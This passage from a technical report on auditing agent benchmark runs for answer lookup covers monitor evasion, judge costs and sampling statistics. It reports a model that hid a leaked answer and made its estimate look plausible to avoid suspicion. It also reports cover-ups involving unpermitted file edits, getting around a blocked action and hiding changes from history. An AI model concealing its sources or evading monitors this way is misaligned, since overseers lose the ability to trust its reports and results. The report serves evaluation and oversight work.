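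Astra's final answers sometimes disclosed more than its reasoning did. In two of the tests, including the health test, its answers cited the hint more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Young, however, had counted keywords and found far fewer acknowledgments in answers than in reasoning, so auditors should search both.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the monitoring findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors. That is less reassuring for audits of answer lookup, because Astra's reasoning was also shorter and less informative in tests where nobody asked it to hide anything. The overview also says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. This could mean that Astra breaks a rule against answer lookup less often, although OpenAI's tests weren't about answer lookup.

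OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra can conceal complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. This finding matters for tasks that require a lot of reasoning, but an agent needs little reasoning to copy an answer from a page.

Short reasoning can also make an honest run look suspicious. AISI tested how well Astra solves competition maths problems without writing out any reasoning. Astra's time horizon, the length of problem it solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI noted that contamination might have inflated Astra's result. But if models can solve hard problems without looking up the answers or showing their work, a correct answer with no derivation is weaker evidence of lookup than it used to be.

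A monitor that saw only Astra's actions generally did worse than one that could also read its reasoning. OpenAI says that actions alone often reveal highly destructive behaviour, but that subtle misbehaviour can look like an honest mistake. In answer lookup, a leaked page in the tool results is easy to recognise, but the agent's later actions may be the same whether it relied on the page or ignored it.

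### A documented case of concealment

An agent may leave out a source without meaning to hide it. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives stronger evidence of concealment, describing an earlier version of the model that disguised its access to an answer.

The model was working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on a task that asked for a numerical estimate. Its instructions prohibited reading certain database records that contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad query that returned the answer. It submitted the leaked number without reporting the leak, and gave a wider confidence interval than it needed, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

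The card's summary describes what appears to be the same case somewhat differently. In that version, the model tried to solve the problem independently after seeing the answer, and reasoned that its submission shouldn't be too accurate. The accounts differ on whether the model submitted the leaked value, but in both it saw a forbidden answer, didn't disclose this and tried to avoid suspicion.

The concealment was partial, because the model wrote its plan in its reasoning. An auditor who saw only the submitted estimate would have had little reason to suspect anything, but the full transcript contained the broad query, the leaked value and the reasoning about how to make the result look plausible.

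Anthropic also examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. No patterns associated with misconduct were active when the model wrote the query, which suggests that the access was accidental. Patterns associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared, and patterns associated with avoiding suspicion became active when the model widened the interval. Such evidence could help when the written reasoning shows no sign of misconduct, but it requires access to the model's internals. Anthropic examined only two cover-ups this way, too few to estimate how often the method would raise false alarms.

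Anthropic says cover-ups occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. Its automated monitoring, which checked transcripts after the sessions, found clear cases in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. It found none from the final version of the model.

These rates can't be applied to benchmark runs. Most coding sessions contain no forbidden answer, so the model has nothing of this kind to hide. Anthropic also says cover-ups may be more common where the opportunity is more obvious. A more useful rate would be the share of runs with an exposed answer in which the agent hid the exposure, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate it. The monitoring could also have missed cover-ups that the model didn't describe in its reasoning.

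The leaked answer came from a database, not a web page. The other two cover-ups in the card's summary don't involve web lookup either. In one, the model changed files it had no permission to edit, and in the other, it tried to get around a blocked action. The leaked-answer case is therefore evidence that a model can conceal how it got an answer, but not a confirmed case of a browsing agent concealing a web lookup.

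The web lookups described in earlier sections were mostly easy to see in the agents' queries or reasoning. Agents may usually look things up this openly, but an audit is also most likely to find the open cases, so these cases are weak evidence of how many agents hide a lookup successfully.

### Checks that don't rely on the agent's account

Logs kept by the tools help against concealment because the agent doesn't write them. If the Mythos case had involved a web page, a tool log would have contained the query and the returned answer, whatever the agent said afterwards. The evaluator has to store the log where the agent can't edit it, because in one of the other cover-ups the model kept its file changes out of the project's change history.

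The reruns described earlier, with the leaked page blocked or its answer replaced, don't rely on the agent's account either. They can show that the agent's answers depend on the page even if every derivation looks independent. OpenAI used the same logic to detect the influence of hints on Astra, whose answers shifted even when its reasoning didn't mention the hint.

These comparisons still need a good record, because the evaluator must know which questions to rerun and which pages to block. If the log is incomplete, the evaluator can rerun the whole test with all known copies blocked, but an unknown copy would remain available in both runs and wouldn't affect the difference between their scores.

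Score comparisons are also poor at finding rare behaviour. One concealed lookup in a test of 1,000 questions changes the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the usual variation between runs. An agent that makes its answers less accurate to avoid suspicion could also reduce the score difference the evaluator is trying to measure. The log may then still show that the agent saw the answer, even though the score comparison suggests it hardly helped.

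## The cost of auditing and how many transcripts to read

The cost of an audit is partly model use and partly human time. A language-model judge is priced by the amount of text it reads, while people cost more the more transcripts they have to check:

cost = (runs × tokens read per run × price per token) + (transcripts people check × hours each × hourly wage)

A script can scan addresses, queries and page text at almost no cost. A judge that compares one page with one question needs a separate call for every page, so its cost also rises with the number of pages the agent retrieves.

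### What published audits cost

Wang and colleagues spent $858 on model use:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Running Tongyi Deep Research | $384 |
| Judge (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | $221 |
| Running Gemini Deep Research | $200 |
| Running Valyu | $35 |
| Running Step Deep Research | $18 |

The judge cost more than half as much as running the main agent, Tongyi. Averaged over the 6,803 questions, judging cost about 3 cents per question and running Tongyi cost about 6 cents. Tests with long runs take more reading per question. MedMCQA had 31% of the questions but about 44% of the turns. Gemini cost $200 for at most 200 questions, so running it on all 6,803 would have cost at least $6,800. The $858 doesn't include the researchers' time for checking flags and labelling questions.

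*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and used 2.5 billion tokens, or $1.84 and 115,000 tokens per run. At the September 2025 prices the paper lists, running those tokens through a judge once would have cost about $250 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, less than 1% of the cost of the runs, and $37,500 with Claude Opus 4.1, which would have nearly doubled the cost of the evaluation.

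Prices for small open models are still low. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) used three Qwen models as judges, which read 1.6 billion tokens for about $288 at September 2026 prices, or 18 cents per million. The judges' output made up only about 4% of that cost. At the same price, the leaderboard's 2.5 billion tokens would cost about $450. An evaluator would have to test whether such cheap judges can recognise answer lookup.

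The price per token can also be a poor guide to the total cost, because some judges read the same text many times. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, compared judges that grade agents' spreadsheets and presentations against long lists of criteria. One of them, AutoRubric, makes a separate call for each criterion and includes the whole transcript every time, so with a median of 104 criteria per task, it reads a typical transcript about 100 times. The researchers stopped its run with GPT-5.4 early because of the cost. Their own judge, Gandalf, grades many criteria in one session. With Gemini 3 Flash, it matched the accuracy of the strongest alternative at a fifth of the cost.

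An auditor could similarly ask in one call whether the agent saw the answer, used it or deliberately searched for it. But Mohl and colleagues found that judges sometimes became confused when one prompt covered several issues, and they suggest more focused prompts. The saving is only useful if the judge stays accurate, so a combined prompt needs its own validation.

Human review usually costs much more than a cheap model judge. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) estimates that a trained rater needs 6 to 8 minutes to score a five-minute voice conversation. For 100 conversations, three raters would need about 35 hours in total, while two model judges would cost a few dollars. This is a rough internal estimate for a different task, but browsing audits likely have the same imbalance. At 18 cents per million tokens, a judge could read 1,266 transcripts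 of 115,000 tokens each for about $26. If people then spent ten minutes on each of 200 flags at $50 an hour, their time would cost about $1,700.

Auditors can save human time by sending people only the cases on which several LLM judges disagree. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes this method for answers to database questions. Running three judges cost $31 per 1,000 questions, and about 10% of the cases went to people. In an audit for answer lookup, people would not see lookups that every judge missed or false alarms that every judge raised.

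### When a transcript is too long for the judge

A model can read only as much text at once as fits in its context window. The transcript of an average run from the leaderboard fits in many current models' windows, but Mohl and colleagues cite evaluations that use 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task. An evaluator has to split transcripts that long into segments.

According to Meridian Labs' documentation page *Multi Agent*, Inspect Scout cuts a transcript into segments that fill at most 80% of the judge's context window, then asks the same question about each segment separately. For a yes-or-no question, one "yes" is enough to flag the whole transcript.

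This rule suits answer lookup, because a single leaked page matters however many clean pages surround it. But every extra segment is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge correctly clears a clean segment with probability c, and its errors are independent, it clears a clean transcript of k segments with probability cᵏ. The table applies this to a run of 10 million tokens, the longest that Anthropic describes for BrowseComp, with a judge that clears 99.8% of clean segments:

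| Judge's context window | Segments | Clean transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 tokens | 13 | 2.6% |
| 200,000 tokens | 63 | 11.8% |

By default, Inspect Scout averages numerical answers across segments and takes the most common answer when the judge chooses between labels. Both defaults can hide a lookup that appears in only one segment. If a judge scored one segment 3 for a clear lookup and four others 0, the average would be 0.6. If it labelled the same segments instead, the result would be "no lookup". An auditor who wants scores should keep the highest one, which the tool also allows.

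Splitting a transcript can also separate related evidence. The agent may give a provisional answer in one segment and open the leaked page in the next, so neither segment shows that the answer changed. The judge needs the test question and correct answer with every segment, or it may not recognise the leaked page. In a split transcript, exposure is easier to detect than use, because the page with the question and answer usually fits in one segment.

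Some settings save money by leaving text out. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* lists options to drop the agent's reasoning or its tool calls and their output. Dropping the tool output would remove the leaked page, and dropping the reasoning would remove some of the best evidence that the agent used it. Another shortcut is to read only the top-level agent's messages, but this misses lookups by subagents. A third is to read only the messages after the last time the software compressed the history, which leaves out everything earlier. Inspect Scout avoids that loss by default because it joins the messages from before and after each compression.

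### How many clean transcripts rule out a given rate

An evaluator who can't audit every run might read a random sample and find no lookups. The size of the sample determines how high the real rate could still be.

Let p be the share of runs with answer lookup and s the reader's sensitivity. The chance that a randomly chosen transcript contains a lookup and the reader notices it is p × s. The chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is therefore (1 − p × s)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

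n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p × s)

If the evaluator reads n transcripts and finds no answer lookup, a lookup rate of p or higher is unlikely, because it would have produced a finding at least 95% of the time. The formula assumes that people check every flag and discard the false alarms.

| Rate to rule out | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 0.7 | Sensitivity 0.8 | Sensitivity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 119 | 85 | 74 | 59 |
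| 1% | 598 | 427 | 373 | 299 |
| 0.24% | 2,495 | 1,782 | 1,559 | 1,247 |

The first row reproduces Mohl and colleagues' recommendations for ruling out a 5% rate, which are about 75 transcripts for human readers with 80% sensitivity and about 120 for model judges with 50% sensitivity. Their figures for a 2.5% rate appear to be a mistake. They give 99 transcripts for a perfect reader and 199 for a judge with 50% sensitivity, but the formula gives those numbers for a 3% rate. For 2.5%, it gives 119 and 239.

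The formula also treats the transcripts as independent. If an agent attempts each question four times and finds the same leaked page each time, 120 transcripts from 30 questions provide much less information than 120 from different questions. An evaluator should therefore sample questions first and avoid drawing several attempts at the same one.

Estimating a rate takes more transcripts than ruling one out. To estimate p to within ±w with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

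n = 1.96² × ps(1 − ps) ÷ (s × w)²

For a rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a margin of error of 5 percentage points, the required sample is 177 transcripts, the same as in Mohl and colleagues' worked example. They suggest about 200 transcripts as a general target.

### Rare lookups call for reading everything

The 0.24% in the table is the share of BrowseComp questions that Anthropic marked wrong after rechecking its single-agent run. To rule out that rate with a sensitivity of 0.70, the figure for Mohl and colleagues' GPT-5.4 judge, an auditor needs about 1,800 transcripts, but BrowseComp has only 1,266 questions. Estimating the rate to within half its value would take about 9,100 transcripts, or more than seven complete runs of the test.

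The formula somewhat overestimates how many transcripts must be read, because it assumes an endless supply of runs and BrowseComp is a fixed set. If exactly three of 1,266 runs contained a lookup, the same judge would have a 95% chance of catching at least one after reading about 1,140 of them. That is 90% of the test, so sampling saves little reading.

Carefully reading a small random sample finds far fewer lookups than having a model screen every transcript. If people read 200 randomly chosen transcripts and never missed a lookup, they would have a 40% chance of finding at least one of the three, and would find about 0.5 on average. If GPT-5.4 read all 1,266 with a sensitivity of 0.70, it would catch 2.1 of the three on average and have a 97% chance of catching at least one. At its specificity of 0.84, it would also raise about 200 false alarms. People checking the transcripts it flagged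 would still read about 200, but on average they would find more than four times as many lookups.

When lookups are rare, the evaluator should therefore use a cheap method to screen every transcript and reserve careful reading for the transcripts it flags. Even then, catching one lookup is much easier than catching them all. An evaluator correcting a score needs to find all three, and GPT-5.4 would have only a 34% chance of flagging them all.

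### Why measuring sensitivity costs the most

To find out how many lookups a judge misses, an evaluator needs transcripts that are known to contain one. Clean transcripts don't help, however many there are. With m confirmed lookups and a sensitivity of s, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(s(1 − s) ÷ m)

Mohl and colleagues aim for 100 confirmed cases. If the true sensitivity is 0.5, that sample estimates it with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If it is 0.85, the lower end of the confidence interval is about 0.78.

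If 10% of transcripts contain answer lookup, finding 100 cases requires reading about 1,000 random transcripts. At a rate of 1% it requires about 10,000, and at 0.24% about 42,000, which is 33 complete runs of BrowseComp. People have to read all of them in full, because a judge's output doesn't show which cases it missed.

The evaluator can reduce this work by sampling flagged and unflagged transcripts separately. Most lookups should be among the flagged transcripts, so people read all or most of those and only a small share of the rest. The evaluator then reweights the results to represent all the runs, as Mohl and colleagues did.

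How much this saves depends on the judge and the base rate. Mohl and colleagues checked 333 transcripts for access to answers and found 62 violations. At a base rate of roughly 15%, a random sample of the same size would have contained about 50, so the gain was small. They had aimed for 100, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity ran from 0.58 to 0.84.

The gain is much larger when lookups are rare and the judge raises few false alarms. In the earlier example with 10,000 transcripts and 100 lookups, the narrow judge flagged 99 transcripts, 83 of them correctly. A random sample of 99 transcripts would contain about one lookup.

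### A staged audit from start to finish

An evaluator can combine these methods so that each step passes fewer transcripts to the next. The table uses Wang and colleagues' MedQA results for most steps and marks the numbers that are assumed. The audit looks for exposed answers.

| Step | Runs examined | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scan the addresses | 1,273 | 401 match | Reported |
| 2. Compare page text with the question | 401 | 50 match | Reported, but assumes that the text scan catches every explicit leak |
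| 3. Ask the judge | 50 | 34 flagged, 16 cleared | Reported |
| 4. Check the flags by hand | 34 | 32 confirmed | Lowest number consistent with the reported check |
| 5. Read the runs the judge cleared | 16 | 3 exposed answers | Assumed |
| 6. Read a random sample of the runs that never reached the judge | 200 of 1,223 | 1 exposed answer | Assumed |

The first four steps find 32 exposed answers, and the last two estimate how many they missed. People read all 16 runs that the judge cleared, so the three exposed answers found there count once each. Each run in the random sample represents about 6.1 runs (1,223 ÷ 200), so the one exposed answer found there counts as about six. The estimated total is 32 + 3 + 6 = 41 exposed answers, or 3.2% of the test. The first four steps found about 78% of them.

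This estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on one transcript. Finding one case in a sample of 200 is consistent with 1 to 31 cases among the 1,223 runs, so the share caught by the first four steps could be between 48% and 89%. If the sample had contained no cases, the 1,223 runs could still have included as many as 16.

People read 250 transcripts in this audit instead of 1,273, and the random sample takes most of their time. If they need 5 minutes for each of the 50 runs the judge read, because they can go straight to the matching page, and 20 minutes for each of the 200 runs in the random sample, then steps 4 and 5 take about 4 hours and step 6 takes about 67. An evaluator who only wants to correct the score for known cases could skip the sample, but would then have to report 32 as a minimum.

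The scans save very little money here. At Wang and colleagues' average of 3 cents per question, the judge could read all 1,273 runs for about $41. (If their judge read only runs with a matching address, it cost closer to 7 cents per question, and the total would be about $86.) Reading every run would let the judge catch answers at addresses missing from the list, and should add only two or three false alarms at the specificity it showed on MedQA. For transcripts this short, the evaluator should probably let the judge read everything and use the scans to show reviewers where to look.

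Filtering first makes more sense when transcripts are long. At 18 cents per million tokens, a judge would cost $1.80 to read a 10-million-token transcript, so reading 1,273 of them would cost about $2,300 and reading 50 would cost $90. With a more expensive judge, the difference could be tens of thousands of dollars.

The evaluator can also reuse the 250 human-labelled runs to test a cheaper judge or a new prompt without more human reading. The weights still apply because they depend on how the evaluator chose the transcripts, not on which judge reads them later.
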